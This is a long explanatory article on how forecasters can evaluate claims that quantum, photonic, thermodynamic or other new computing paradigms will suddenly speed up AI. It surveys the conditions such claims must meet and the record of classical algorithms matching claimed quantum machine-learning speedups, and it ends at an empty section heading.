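# How Forecasters Should Weigh Claims That a New Computing Paradigm Will Suddenly Accelerate AI

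## What these claims say, and what counts as sudden

A new computing paradigm differs from mainstream digital silicon chips in its physics or basic design. Almost all AI now runs on digital silicon, mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs). Quantum computers work with controlled quantum states, photonic computers with light, and analog computers with continuous physical quantities such as voltages. Neuromorphic chips imitate networks of nerve cells, and thermodynamic chips use random electrical noise. Companies and laboratories developing these machines regularly announce that one of them will make AI at least a thousand times faster or cheaper. If such a claim quickly came true, forecasts that extend past trends in AI could be off by years.

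### Claims from 2025 and 2026

A photonic quantum chip from China drew headlines in November 2025. The Chip Hub for Integrated Photonics Xplore (CHIPX), a research institute, developed it with the Shanghai start-up TuringQ. Tom's Hardware, in *New Chinese optical quantum chip allegedly 1,000x faster than Nvidia GPUs*, repeated the developer's claim that the chip was 1,000 times faster than Nvidia's chips "at AI tasks". The World Internet Conference (2025), which gave the chip an award, applied the same factor to efficiency in developing targeted cancer drugs. Its award page also mentions training large AI models but gives no figure for that use. The Quantum Insider, in *China's New Photonic Quantum Chip Promises 1,000-Fold Gains for Complex Computing Tasks* (2025), cautioned that the gains depend heavily on the task, and the website PostQuantum called the episode a case study in "quantum-washing".

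The claims for thermodynamic computing are larger. In October 2025, the American start-up Extropic announced in *Thermodynamic Computing From Zero to One* that its approach could use 10,000 times less energy than GPUs for generative AI. A GPU multiplies large tables of numbers to calculate a list of probabilities, then draws a sample from the list. Extropic's chip avoids this multiplication by using many small circuits whose voltages move randomly between two levels. A programmer sets how much of its time each circuit spends at each level, depending partly on its neighbours. Together the circuits settle into samples from the desired distribution. Only neighbouring circuits communicate, so the chip uses little energy to move data, which accounts for most of a GPU's energy use. Extropic has made prototype circuits, but the factor of 10,000 comes from simulations of small sections of a planned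 chip on small benchmarks.

A rival company, Unconventional AI, is at an earlier stage. Its founder, Naveen Rao, told reporters in June 2026 that computing with coupled oscillators could cut AI's power use a thousandfold. The Next Web reported in *Unconventional AI releases its first model, built on an oscillator architecture* that the company had no physical chip and ran its first image generator on a software simulation of one.

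The best-supported quantum claim appeared in April 2026. In *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data*, Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026) proved that a small quantum computer can classify and compress large data sets using exponentially less memory than an ordinary computer needs for the same accuracy. For film reviews and genetic data, they calculated that it would need ten thousand to a million times less memory. *Unleashing the Advantage of Quantum AI*, a Quantum Frontiers blog post about the work, raises the prospect of "quantum-enhanced AI overpowering classical AI", but also states that the results do not yet imply any immediate use for large language models.

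These factors measure different things. Extropic and Rao promise lower energy use, Zhao and colleagues promise lower memory use, and only the press version of the CHIPX claim is about faster AI in general. Using less energy allows more AI only to the extent that power supply limits AI, and a millionfold reduction in memory may not save any time. Sometimes the new technology does not do the computing. *China supercharges AI with 100-fold faster optical chip breakthrough* (Zhang, July 2026) describes a system from Peking University that uses light to carry data between standard electronic chips. This may well be valuable, but it improves the existing paradigm rather than replacing it.

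### Qubits, steps and running time

An ordinary bit is either zero or one. A quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a superposition, a weighted combination of zero and one, and a quantum computer links the states of many qubits so it can manipulate them together. Contact with the surroundings destroys these states. In superconducting circuits, one of the leading designs, this happens within tens of microseconds, according to Scientific American's *Quantum computing is reaching its make-or-break moment*. Engineers therefore distinguish the physical qubit, a single noisy device, from the logical qubit, an error-protected unit built from many physical qubits.

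Scientific American reports that each logical qubit usually requires 100 to 1,000 physical qubits, and that existing machines have several hundred physical qubits. Zhao and colleagues need just under 60 logical qubits for their examples, or roughly 6,000 to 60,000 physical qubits at that ratio. Researchers at the California Institute of Technology and the start-up Oratomic have proposed a scheme that needs only about five physical qubits per logical qubit. If that ratio also held for a machine this small, about 300 physical qubits would be enough. The wait for a demonstration depends heavily on which ratio proves right.

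Theorists usually compare a quantum algorithm with a conventional one by counting steps. If the quantum algorithm takes *q* steps, the conventional one takes *q*² steps for a quadratic speedup, *q*⁴ for a quartic speedup, and a number such as 2 to the power *q* for an exponential speedup. For *q* = 1,000, these are a million, a trillion, and a 302-digit number. The most dramatic claims rely on exponential speedups, which are hard to find. An AI-assisted proof from late 2026, described by Swayne (2026) in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, established that a quantum algorithm can read its input exponentially fewer times than a conventional one only for problems with special structure.

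A quantum computer that needs fewer steps than a conventional one can still take longer, because each step may be slower. As an illustration in round numbers, if a conventional system performs 10¹⁴ steps a second across all its parallel circuits and a quantum computer performs 10⁵, each quantum step has to replace a billion conventional ones just to break even. With a quadratic speedup, that happens only on jobs of at least 10¹⁸ conventional steps, which take both machines nearly three hours, and the conventional system finishes any shorter job first. With a quartic speedup, the break-even point comes after a hundredth of a second, and with an exponential one, after about 35 quantum steps. The practical value of a speedup therefore depends heavily on its type, and even a proven quadratic speedup can be useless in practice.

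### Measuring suddenness in years of progress

A thousandfold gain is less sudden than it sounds because AI's computing power already grows so fast. *Trends in AI* (2026), a set of estimates from the research group Epoch AI last updated in November 2026, puts growth in the computing power used to train leading language models at five times a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six times. AI chip performance per dollar has grown much more slowly, by 49% a year since 2023. Most of the difference comes from spending on training runs, which rises about 3.5-fold each year. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year.

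Dividing the logarithm of a claimed gain by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor converts the gain into years of progress.

| Claimed gain | Years of growth in training compute (5× a year) | Years of growth in AI chip sales (2.5× a year) | Years of growth in chip performance per dollar (1.49× a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.4 | 2.5 | 5.8 |
| 100-fold | 2.9 | 5.0 | 11.5 |
| 1,000-fold | 4.3 | 7.5 | 17.3 |
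| 10,000-fold | 5.7 | 10.1 | 23.1 |

A chip that delivered a thousand times more performance per dollar would achieve 17 years of chip progress in one product. The computing used to train a leading AI model grows by the same factor in a little over four years, or five if the true growth rate is at the low end of Epoch AI's interval. The last column shows how extraordinary a claim is as engineering, while the training compute column shows how far a forecaster of AI would have to move a date if the claim were true. Those shifts are much smaller than the headlines suggest. They are smaller still if the forecaster uses effective compute, which adjusts computing power for improvements in algorithms and therefore grows faster.

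Growth in training compute could slow. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth since 2018, and Epoch AI expects developers to reach the longest worthwhile length, around nine months, in about 2027. Epoch AI also says in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* that the top companies may within a few years hold so large a share of the world's AI chips that their supply can grow only as fast as total production. If growth in training compute fell to 2.5-fold a year, a thousandfold gain would equal seven and a half years of growth instead of four, so the same breakthrough would count as more sudden.

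Researchers who study jumps in technology trends call them discontinuities and measure them by how many years of progress at the earlier rate arrive at once. The timing matters because a thousandfold gain introduced gradually over ten years only doubles the yearly growth factor, from five to ten, which is a large acceleration but hardly a jump. A sensible threshold for "sudden" is several years' worth of progress arriving within about one year.

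Suddenness matters most to people who forecast takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Forecasters disagree about whether takeoff would last months or decades. A jump in hardware shortly before or during takeoff could shorten it, and how much depends on how strongly AI progress responds to extra computing power.

### What must hold for a claim to matter

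A new computing paradigm speeds up AI suddenly only if seven conditions all hold. Different evidence bears on each.

1. The gain is real. For algorithms the evidence consists of proofs, together with the record of attempts to find a conventional method that does as well. Zhao and colleagues have a proof. Extropic has an independent replication, which the company paid for, but it reproduces the simulations and cannot show how a finished chip would perform.

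2. It covers a computation that AI uses. If a machine speeds up half the work of a training run a thousandfold and leaves the other half alone, the run finishes not quite twice as fast. At fivefold growth a year, that is worth five months. The evidence here is a breakdown of where AI systems spend their time, set against the tasks for which the new machine has a demonstrated advantage. A team in Hefei did use a real 72-qubit quantum computer to help adapt a language model. The improvement in training performance, as the South China Morning Post relayed it from a state-owned newspaper, was 8.4%.

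3. Data gets in and answers get out. Many quantum algorithms assume that the computer can consult all its data in superposition, whereas film reviews and most other records arrive one at a time. Zhao and colleagues deal with this by making a small adjustment to the qubits for each record and then discarding it. The price is that the number of records they need grows with the square of the number of times the algorithm consults the data. Analog and optical machines have their own version of the problem. Microsoft's paper *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* blames frequent, energy-hungry conversions to and from digital form for limiting the efficiency of most unconventional computers. Only measurements of the whole process, from stored data to usable answer, settle the matter.

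4. The gain shows at useful sizes. Unconventional AI's *Un-0*, the image generator that runs on simulated oscillators, comes in two versions, for pictures 32 and 64 pixels across. Success there says little about models thousands of times larger. Benchmarks at increasing sizes are the relevant evidence, along with calculations of the break-even size, the problem size above which the new machine finishes first.

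5. The hardware arrives on time. The National Academies' *Quantum Computing* (2019) drew on directors of large engineering projects, who put the minimum time from a finished design to a working complex system at about 8 to 10 years. In 2026 William Oliver, a quantum engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that larger-scale quantum computers might be about 20 years away. Companies publish faster schedules, and a forecaster can compare their earlier schedules with what they delivered.

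6. It beats the incumbent of that date. The incumbent is the mainstream hardware and software that the new machine must outperform when it arrives. Announcements nearly always compare a future machine with a present-day chip. If chip performance per dollar keeps growing by 49% a year, a thousandfold advantage over today's chips shrinks to about 41-fold after eight years and 19-fold after ten. The histories of earlier challengers to mainstream chips bear directly on this condition.

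7. Users adopt it at scale. The largest known AI data centre has the capacity of 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, and a site of the biggest class takes about two years to build, by Epoch AI's figures. A new machine has to reach comparable numbers and run the software that AI developers use. Lightmatter, an American company that built a photonic processor for AI, opened *A New Kind of Computer* (2025), its own announcement of the research, by calling the processor a look at what may come tomorrow. The problem to solve today, it wrote, was connecting millions of chips, and it was "fully committed" to that. The evidence on adoption lies in orders, production volumes and the history of hardware that did spread, above all the GPU.

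Since every condition must hold, a claim can be no more probable than its least likely condition. A strong proof therefore raises the overall probability less than one might expect, because it nearly settles the first condition but doesn't change the probability of adoption.

For most of the conditions, a forecaster can start with past cases. A reference class is a set of earlier cases that resemble the one in question, and the base rate is the share of them that turned out a given way. If 3 of 20 earlier challengers had outperformed the mainstream chips of their day, the base rate would be 15%, and a forecaster would need specific reasons to give the next challenger a much higher or lower probability. Choosing the class takes judgment because one case can fit several. The CHIPX chip is a photonic device, a quantum device, and the subject of a press report that applied a figure for one task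 to another. Claims of these three types may have held up at different rates.

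## Quantum speedups for machine learning and the classical algorithms that caught up

Claimed gains are easier to check for algorithms than for machines, because theorists don't have to wait for hardware. Quantum machine learning has a long record of such checks. Starting in 2008, researchers proposed exponential speedups for many common data-analysis tasks. In 2018 a student showed that a classical algorithm, meaning one for an ordinary computer, could come close to matching one of the best of these speedups, and similar results for others soon followed. A theorem from October 2026 establishes how much quantum advantage remains for many of these tasks.

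### The linear-systems algorithm and its conditions

Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd (2008), in *Quantum algorithm for linear systems of equations*, gave a quantum algorithm for systems of linear equations, written *Ax* = *b*, where *A* is an *N*-by-*N* matrix (a table of numbers), *b* is a known list of *N* numbers, and *x* is the list to be found. Fitting a model to data often means solving such a system. A classical computer needs *N* steps just to write *x* down, whereas the quantum algorithm's step count grows only with the logarithm of *N*.

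The quantum algorithm manages this by encoding lists in the amplitudes of a group of qubits, which are the weights in their superposition, instead of writing out *x*. Thirty qubits can encode a billion numbers. The algorithm loads *b* in this form and splits it into components along the eigenvectors of *A*, the directions in which *A* only stretches or shrinks a list. It then divides each component by its stretch factor to solve the system. This division succeeds only with some probability, and the algorithm needs more repetitions if the largest and smallest stretch factors are far apart. It ends with qubits whose amplitudes are proportional to *x*.

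The ratio of the largest stretch factor to the smallest is the condition number, κ. If each row of *A* has *s* nonzero entries and the permitted error is ε, the quantum algorithm takes about *s*²κ² log *N* / ε steps. A standard classical method takes about *Ns*√κ log(1/ε). For a billion equations with ten nonzero entries per row and an error of 1%, the quantum algorithm takes fewer steps by these formulas, by a factor of about 7,000 when κ is 10 but only seven when κ is 1,000. In later versions, the number of steps grows more slowly with κ.

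Researchers soon proposed similar algorithms for clustering, data fitting, classification and the ranking of web pages. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reviewed them in an essay that Nature Physics published in April 2015 as *Read the fine print* (2015). Aaronson, in *Quantum Machine Learning Algorithms*, the longer title of the same essay, listed four conditions for the linear-systems algorithm to keep its exponential speedup:

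1. The computer can load *b* quickly. Quantum random access memory (QRAM), a proposed device that would let a quantum computer read many stored data items in superposition, could do this in theory. It works only if no few entries of *b* dominate the rest, or if the memory also stores where the large entries are.
2. The matrix is sparse, with few nonzero entries in each row, or has some other structure that lets a quantum computer apply it quickly.
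3. The condition number stays small as the system grows.
4. The user needs only summary information about *x*, such as the position of a very large entry. Learning one particular entry takes about *N* repetitions in general.

Aaronson also warned that a problem narrow enough to meet all four conditions might have a fast classical solution too. His example was a 2013 quantum algorithm for deciding which of two clusters a data point belongs to. When the data are uniform enough for a quantum computer to load easily, random sampling on a classical computer also works, though the number of steps grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, where ε is the error. The quantum speedup is therefore quadratic rather than exponential, or about a factor of a hundred at 1% error.

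### A recommendation system that met the conditions

*Quantum Recommendation Systems* (Kerenidis and Prakash, 2016) proposed an algorithm that seemed to escape these problems. It recommends products for a company like Amazon or Netflix, which may have 100 million users and a million products. The users' preferences form a matrix with a row for each user and a column for each product. The algorithm assumes that a low-rank matrix closely approximates the true one, because most people's tastes fall into a few types. In a matrix of rank *k*, every row is a weighted sum of the same *k* rows.

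The company stores its data in a structure that it updates whenever a new rating arrives, and from which a quantum computer with suitable memory could quickly prepare the superpositions it needs. The limit on output doesn't matter, because one random draw from a user's predicted preferences is enough for a recommendation. The number of steps is polynomial in *k* and in the logarithm of the matrix size, and does not depend on sparsity or the condition number. After a long preparatory calculation, the classical systems of the time still needed about *k* steps per product for every recommendation, or 100 million steps for a million products at rank 100.

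That comparison was with the best known classical algorithm, which need not be the best possible. The physicist John Preskill noted in his survey *Quantum Computing in the NISQ era and beyond* (2018) that there was no convincing argument that a classical computer couldn't do the same task equally fast. Aaronson had already asked Ewin Tang, an undergraduate at the University of Texas at Austin, to find such an argument. He recounted in *Customers who liked this quantum recommendation engine might also like its dequantization* (July 2018) that it had seemed obvious to him that no fast classical algorithm existed. Tang tried for a year to prove this and then found a fast classical algorithm. Before the result went online, Tang explained it for four hours to a group of experts that included Kerenidis and Prakash, and the group agreed that it looked solid.

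Aaronson had warned three years earlier that a classical algorithm might match the quantum one, but he still expected the quantum speedup to survive. A forecaster should therefore give little weight to expert confidence that no classical algorithm will match a quantum algorithm, unless a proof supports it.

### Tang's algorithm, step by step

The algorithm in Tang's *A quantum-inspired classical algorithm for recommendation systems* (2019) starts from the same data structure as the quantum one. A binary tree stores each user's row. The bottom nodes hold the square and the sign of each entry, and each higher node holds the sum of the two nodes below it, so the top node holds the squared length of the row. For the row (3, 4), the bottom nodes hold 9 and 16 and the top node holds 25. One more tree does the same for the lengths of the rows. A new rating changes only the nodes above it, about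 20 in a row of a million products.

These trees make it easy to sample entries with probability proportional to their squared size. The algorithm starts at the top and moves down, choosing each branch at random in proportion to the numbers in the nodes. From (3, 4) it picks the first entry with probability 9/25 and the second with probability 16/25. Measuring a quantum state with amplitudes proportional to 3 and 4 gives the same probabilities. Tang realized that the structure Kerenidis and Prakash had designed for preparing quantum states also lets a classical computer sample this way. Researchers use the term "sampling and query access" for the ability both to sample entries of a data table like this and to read any entry directly.

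With this access, the algorithm can estimate the inner product of two lists, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For *x* = (3, 4) and *y* = (1, 2), it picks a position *i* with probability proportional to *x*ᵢ² and outputs 25·*y*ᵢ/*x*ᵢ, where 25 is the squared length of *x*.

| Position drawn | Probability | Output | Probability × output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9/25 | 25 × 1/3 ≈ 8.33 | 3 |
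| 2 | 16/25 | 25 × 2/4 = 12.5 | 8 |

The mean output is 11, the true value of 3×1 + 4×2. A single draw has a standard deviation of 2, so the average of 100 draws is typically within about 0.2 of the truth. The number of draws needed depends on the error allowed relative to the Euclidean lengths of the two lists, not on how many entries they have. The estimator does badly when the inner product is tiny compared with those lengths, because the random error is then much larger than the answer.

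The next step is to find a low-rank approximation of the whole preference matrix. Tang adapted a 1998 method by Frieze, Kannan and Vempala. The algorithm samples a limited number of rows with probability proportional to their squared length, then the same number of columns, and rescales the entries where they cross to form a small square matrix. It calculates this matrix's singular vectors, which describe the main patterns in it, and its singular values, which measure how strong each pattern is. It keeps only the patterns above a chosen strength. The size of the small matrix depends on the rank and the permitted error, but not on the number of users or products. Writing out the approximation to the full matrix would take too long, so the algorithm stores only the list of sampled rows and some small matrices used to combine them into the approximation.

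To draw a recommendation for one user, the algorithm first estimates the inner product of the user's row with each sampled row. Multiplying the results by the small matrices gives a weight for every sampled row, and the weighted sum of these rows is the user's predicted preferences. This sum has a million entries, so the algorithm draws from it without calculating it in full. It picks one of the weighted rows with probability proportional to its squared length and draws a product from that row. Because the rows' contributions to a product can cancel, the algorithm then looks up what every sampled row contributes and accepts the product with a probability equal to the square of the summed contributions, divided by the number of rows times the sum of their squares. If two rows contribute 3 and 3, this probability is 36/36, and the algorithm always accepts. If they contribute 3 and −1, it is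 4/20, so the algorithm usually rejects the product and draws again.

Tang proved that the classical algorithm's recommendations are as good as the quantum algorithm's, up to constant factors, and that its running time is only polynomially longer, so the quantum algorithm no longer had an exponential speedup. Aaronson called the result "both a defeat and a victory for quantum algorithms research", because Tang's algorithm was also exponentially faster than earlier classical ones and Tang had found it by way of a quantum algorithm.

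Neither version was close to practical use. Both belong to a line of research that makes strong assumptions about the data, and Tang's analysis requires the company to know a constant fraction of all preferences. Standard matrix completion methods can work with far less. With 100 million users, a million products and rank 100, they need roughly one entry in ten thousand, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

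### How the method spread

Researchers came to use the term dequantization for finding a classical algorithm that matches a quantum one up to a polynomial factor, given comparable access to the data. By the end of 2018, they had done this for several other tasks. Tang's *An overview of quantum-inspired classical sampling* explains that all these results combine the same three tools: estimating inner products, sampling from weighted sums, and low-rank approximation.

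Principal component analysis, which finds the main directions in which data vary, is close to the low-rank step. Clustering requires the distance from a point to the centre of a group, which can be rewritten as a single large inner product. For regression and linear systems with a low-rank matrix, the algorithm finds the main patterns, estimates how much each contributes to the solution and samples from their sum. Two groups published this last result independently, and one included Seth Lloyd, a co-author of the 2008 quantum algorithm. The quantum proposals for clustering and principal components were five years old when classical algorithms caught up, and those for recommendations and low-rank systems were two years old.

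By 2020, theorists had dequantized the low-rank case of the quantum singular value transformation, a general method for changing a matrix's singular values that includes most of the earlier algorithms as special cases. Tang's rule of thumb was that a linear-algebra problem can probably be dequantized if it takes place in a low-dimensional space. The hard part is then finding that space, which sampling does well. Some researchers now develop both the quantum and classical algorithms themselves. *Quantum (Inspired) D²-sampling with Applications* (2024), for example, presents quantum algorithms based on a sampling method used in clustering, along with their classical counterparts.

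Classical algorithms are still catching up with claimed quantum speedups. In *A Quantum-Inspired Dequantization Method for Diagonally Weighted Matrix Functions*, Isogai, Murao and Yamasaki (2026) removed a speedup that earlier techniques could not. The quantum algorithm picks useful features for a learning method by inverting a matrix whose size grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. A classical computer cannot sample from that matrix directly, and the matrix need not be sparse. But the matrix is a product of simpler parts, and a classical computer can sample from the part that describes how the data are distributed. The squares of that part's entries add up to one, so at most 100 entries can be 0.1 or larger. The classical method keeps only entries above such a threshold and calculates with the small block that remains. A quantum algorithm can therefore lose its exponential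 advantage even where the usual sampling access is missing.

### Large exponents and tests on data

A classical algorithm that is "only polynomially slower" than a quantum one can still be far too slow to use. Aaronson reported exponents of 33 and 24 for the first version of Tang's algorithm. In the revised version, the guaranteed running time grows with the twelfth power of the rank and the twelfth power of 1/ε. At rank 100, the rank factor alone is 10²⁴, while the whole preference matrix for 100 million users and a million products has only 10¹⁴ entries, so by that guarantee a company would do better to read the whole matrix.

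In tests, the algorithms ran much faster than their guarantees, though only on favourable data. Arrazola, Delgado and colleagues (2019) programmed the methods for linear systems and recommendations in *Quantum-inspired algorithms in practice*. Most of the team worked at Xanadu, a Canadian quantum-computing company, and Lloyd again took part. On a random matrix of 40,000 by 20,000 entries with rank 5 and condition number 5, the sampling method took 2,470 seconds, while a direct calculation took 5,192 seconds. The median error in the solution was 8.7%. Errors grew in proportion to both the rank and the condition number, and passed 100% once the condition number reached 100.

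The speedup came from the low-rank step, the older part of the algorithm, which took 84 seconds where the direct method needed 5,191. The newer steps, estimating the contributions and sampling the solution, took about 900 seconds, against less than two for the direct method. Arrazola and colleagues concluded that at practical sizes it is better to do the low-rank step by sampling and the rest by direct calculation. So the method a quantum computer would have to beat in practice is often ordinary randomized linear algebra, which predates the quantum algorithm.

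They also tried an artificial matrix with 2⁵⁰ rows, about a million billion. At rank 3, the average error in the solution was 41% after 4.3 hours of computing. At rank 10, the error was over 400% after 29 hours, though the run took far fewer operations than the roughly 10²² the theoretical bound had suggested, which the computers could not have performed in that time.

For real data, the team used S&P 500 share prices and MovieLens film ratings. They concluded that the methods work well if the matrix is very large and has a low rank and a low condition number, but that practical data sets often have a high rank. The survey *Quantum-Inspired Machine Learning* (2023) found few other experiments and considered it an open question whether dequantized algorithms are useful on practical data. The evidence that these algorithms refute claims of exponential quantum speedups is therefore much stronger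 than the evidence that they are useful in practice.

### The quartic gap

Theorists meanwhile lowered the exponents. They measure progress with ρ, the ratio of a matrix's Frobenius norm to its spectral norm. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, and the spectral norm is the largest singular value, which is the most the matrix can stretch a vector. ρ² is roughly the number of patterns of comparable strength in the matrix. For example, a matrix with 10,000 equal singular values has a ρ of 100.

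Quantum algorithms for linear systems need about ρ queries to the data when the condition number and accuracy are held fixed. A classical regression algorithm from 2022 needed about ρ⁶. Several groups then reached ρ⁴, beginning with an April 2023 revision of Shao and Montanaro's *Faster quantum-inspired algorithms for solving linear systems* (2021). Nobody knew whether classical algorithms could improve further. If they had reached ρ², the quantum advantage would have been only quadratic, which slow quantum hardware easily cancels out.

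*The Quartic Gap Between Quantum and Dequantized Algorithms for Linear Algebra Is Tight* (Chakrabarti, Herman and colleagues, 2026) proves that classical algorithms need about ρ⁴ queries in the worst case, up to a logarithmic factor. The team works at the bank JPMorganChase, and OpenAI's model GPT-6.1 Sol discovered the central proof. At ρ = 100, a quantum algorithm needs about 100 queries and a classical one about 100 million, ignoring constants and logarithms. The claim of an exponential speedup no longer holds for these problems, but quantum algorithms with access to QRAM keep a quartic one.

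The proof uses matrices in which the size of every entry is known but many of the signs are hidden. Sampling by squared size gives no information about the signs, because squaring removes them, and each classical query reveals at most one sign. Chakrabarti and colleagues arranged the equations so that an important part of the solution depends on all the signs at once. A classical algorithm that has queried too few signs cannot determine which entries of the solution are large, so it cannot sample them with the right probabilities. A quantum computer can act on all the signs in one query. A measurement of the resulting state is unlikely to yield the useful part, and raising that probability takes about ρ repetitions.

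The same gap holds for least squares, ridge regression, the top principal component and several other tasks. No one has proved it for the kind of low-rank approximation used in recommendation systems, so the size of the remaining quantum advantage there is unknown. The lower bounds also apply only at high accuracy. For one family of linear systems, the permitted sampling error is about 1%. Chakrabarti and colleagues do not know whether the tasks become easier for classical computers at larger errors.

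The hardest matrices are also fairly small, with on the order of ρ² rows and columns. Reading every entry therefore takes about ρ⁴ queries too, so clever sampling gains nothing over it. At ρ = 100, the matrix has on the order of 100 million entries, which fit easily into a laptop's memory. The theorem counts only queries, not the work of building the data structures and the QRAM, so it proves that an advantage exists but doesn't establish the size at which a quantum computer would finish first.

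### Whether the comparison is fair

Some theorists doubted that dequantization had refuted as much as it seemed to. Sampling and query access is a strong assumption, and Cotler, Huang and McClean (2021) proved in *Revisiting dequantization and quantum advantage in learning tasks* that it can be exponentially more powerful than the copies of quantum states that a quantum algorithm receives. In their simplest example, several very long lists have entries that are all equal, except that the first entry of one list has a minus sign. A classical algorithm with query access finds that list at once by reading the first entry of each. A quantum algorithm needs exponentially many copies of the corresponding states, because the states are almost identical. If a classical algorithm wins partly because it has better access to the data, its success doesn't show that the quantum algorithm was weak.

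The answer to this objection depends on where the data come from. Cotler and colleagues themselves accept the comparison when the data are in ordinary memory, because preparing the quantum states and setting up sampling and query access then both take time exponential in the number of qubits. Tang adds that preparing a quantum state is probably always harder in practice, since it requires a quantum computer. The objection is stronger when the data arrive as quantum states, for instance from a physics experiment. A classical algorithm can then use only measurement results, and the quantum advantage may be much larger.

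The reply holds for most of the data that AI systems learn from, because text, images and purchase records are stored classically. The mismatch also doesn't affect the quartic gap, because Chakrabarti and colleagues gave the quantum and classical algorithms the same input and let the quantum algorithm query it in superposition.

### What dequantization never reached

Dequantization does not remove the original linear-systems algorithm's speedup for sparse matrices of high rank. Sampling works by finding a few strong patterns, but these matrices have many of similar strength. With a million equations and roughly equal singular values, ρ is 1,000 and ρ⁴ is a trillion. If each row has ten nonzero entries, an ordinary solver goes through only ten million numbers on each pass, so dequantized methods are slower than standard ones. The quantum algorithm's step count still grows only with the logarithm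 of the number of equations.

There is also good reason to think no classical algorithm will catch up here. Harrow and colleagues proved that any quantum calculation can be rewritten as a sparse linear system with a moderate condition number. A classical algorithm that solved all such systems as fast as their quantum algorithm would let ordinary computers simulate quantum computers efficiently, which few theorists believe possible. Chakrabarti and colleagues also cite a 2024 proof by Grønlund and Larsen of an exponential gap between quantum and classical algorithms for certain sparse systems. The quantum recommendation algorithm had no comparable support. Before accepting a claim of exponential speedup, a forecaster should look for a proof that classical algorithms with the same access to the data must be slow.

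Problems involving a Fourier transform are another exception. A classical computer needs about as many queries to sample from the transform of a stored list as the list has entries, however good its sampling access to the original. Zhao and colleagues' 2026 result on memory, which uses quantum oracle sketching, is also beyond these methods because it concerns data that the computer reads once and does not store.

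None of this supplies a useful application. As Aaronson pointed out, the linear systems that encode other quantum calculations are extremely artificial, and a real problem still has to meet the requirements for input, conditioning and output. In 2015 he knew of one attempt to check all these requirements for a concrete use, a calculation by Clader, Jacobs and Sprouse of how objects scatter electromagnetic waves. Their matrix was sparse, its condition number appeared to stay bounded, and a formula supplied the data without QRAM. They had not found a classical algorithm that was nearly as fast, but they could not rule one out.

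## Quantum speedups that have survived, and a count of the record

Theorists had justified the speedups overturned in 2018 by comparing them with the best classical algorithm then known. Others have started from a problem that strong evidence suggests is hard for classical computers and built a learning task from it. This guards the speedup against dequantization, but it usually produces a task that nobody needs to solve. The main exception is a 2026 result about memory.

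### Classification built on a code-breaking problem

*A rigorous and robust quantum speed-up in supervised machine learning* (Liu, Arunachalam and Temme, 2020) constructs a task that a quantum computer can learn from ordinary labelled examples, without QRAM. The task uses the discrete logarithm, a problem on which some encryption systems rely. If *p* is a prime number and *g* is a number whose powers leave every remainder from 1 to *p* − 1 when divided by *p*, the discrete logarithm of *x* is the exponent that gives a power of *g* with remainder *x*. No one knows an efficient classical way to find this exponent for large primes, but Peter Shor's 1994 quantum algorithm can find it efficiently.

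In the learning task, a number is labeled + if its logarithm lies in a certain half of the range, and − otherwise. For *p* = 11 and *g* = 2, dividing successive powers of 2 by 11 leaves the remainders 2, 4, 8, 5, 10, 9, 7, 3, 6 and 1. If the first five are labeled +, the labels for the numbers 1 to 10 are − + − + + − − + − +. The labels look random in this order, but they form two blocks when the numbers are sorted by logarithm.

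The quantum computer turns each number *x* into a superposition of *x*, *xg*, *xg*² and so on, whose logarithms are consecutive. The superpositions for two numbers overlap if the numbers' logarithms are close. The quantum computer estimates the overlap for every pair of examples, and an ordinary computer uses these estimates to find the boundary between the two labels. Liu and colleagues proved that this method reaches 99% accuracy with probability at least two-thirds, despite random error in the estimates. They also proved that no efficient classical learner can do noticeably better than guessing, provided the discrete logarithm is hard to compute.

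That condition is widely believed but unproven. A larger limitation is that the designer has to know beforehand that discrete logarithms determine the labels, and there is no reason to expect them to determine the labels of photographs or film reviews. *Relation between quantum advantage in supervised learning and quantum computational advantage* (2023) gives similar examples based on factoring, with the same limitation. Zhao and colleagues describe such work as hiding cryptographic or inherently quantum problems inside contrived tasks.

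For more ordinary tasks, statistics limits quantum speedups. A learner's error usually shrinks only as a power of the number of examples *n*, such as 1/√*n*. A quantum computer has to repeat its measurements until its own random error is equally small, so its step count also grows as a power of *n*. *Statistical Limits of Supervised Quantum Learning* (2020) uses this argument to rule out step counts that grow only with the logarithm of the input size, even if accessing the data in superposition takes no time. Most classical learning methods run in polynomial time, so the argument allows only polynomial speedups over them. It doesn't rule out a larger speedup on the discrete-logarithm task, because no polynomial-time classical method is known for that task.

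### Learning from quantum data

Quantum computers have a firmer advantage when the data are themselves quantum states, because measuring a state gives one outcome and destroys the rest of the information. A learner that processes the state before measuring it can obtain answers that no amount of classical computing could recover from measurement results. *The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning* (Tomašev, McClean and Bausch, 2026), a review from Google, lists several exponential advantages of this kind that need no unproven assumption, but notes that many of them concern theoretical constructs.

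To test whether such an advantage survives noise, Danaci, Patel and colleagues (2026) simulated one task, which they call contrived, in *Evidence of Quantum Machine Learning Advantage with Tens of Noisy Qubits*. Each quantum state gives equal weight to every string of *n* bits and hides a yes-or-no function in the signs of its amplitudes. A fixed rule groups the strings into pairs, and the learner has to name any pair and say whether the function has the same value on both members. A quantum learner works out the pairing rule from training examples, then applies a short quantum circuit that combines the two amplitudes of each pair. Without noise, one measurement then gives a correct answer. The learner it is compared with has to choose its measurements before seeing the labels, and needs exponentially many copies of each state.

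With noise, the rival would still need months or years to take enough measurements at 30 to 40 qubits, at one measurement per microsecond, even with unlimited classical computing. This estimate extrapolates from simulated circuits of up to 22 qubits. Noise also lowers the quantum learner's accuracy. By Danaci and colleagues' formula, a 1% chance of a dephasing error on each of 30 qubits reduces accuracy to 77% when the pairing rule involves all of them, and a 5% chance reduces it to 52%, barely better than guessing. Errors in the circuit lower it further. An experiment on existing machines may be feasible, but its success would matter more for physics and chemistry than for AI systems that learn from text and images.

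### Quantum oracle sketching

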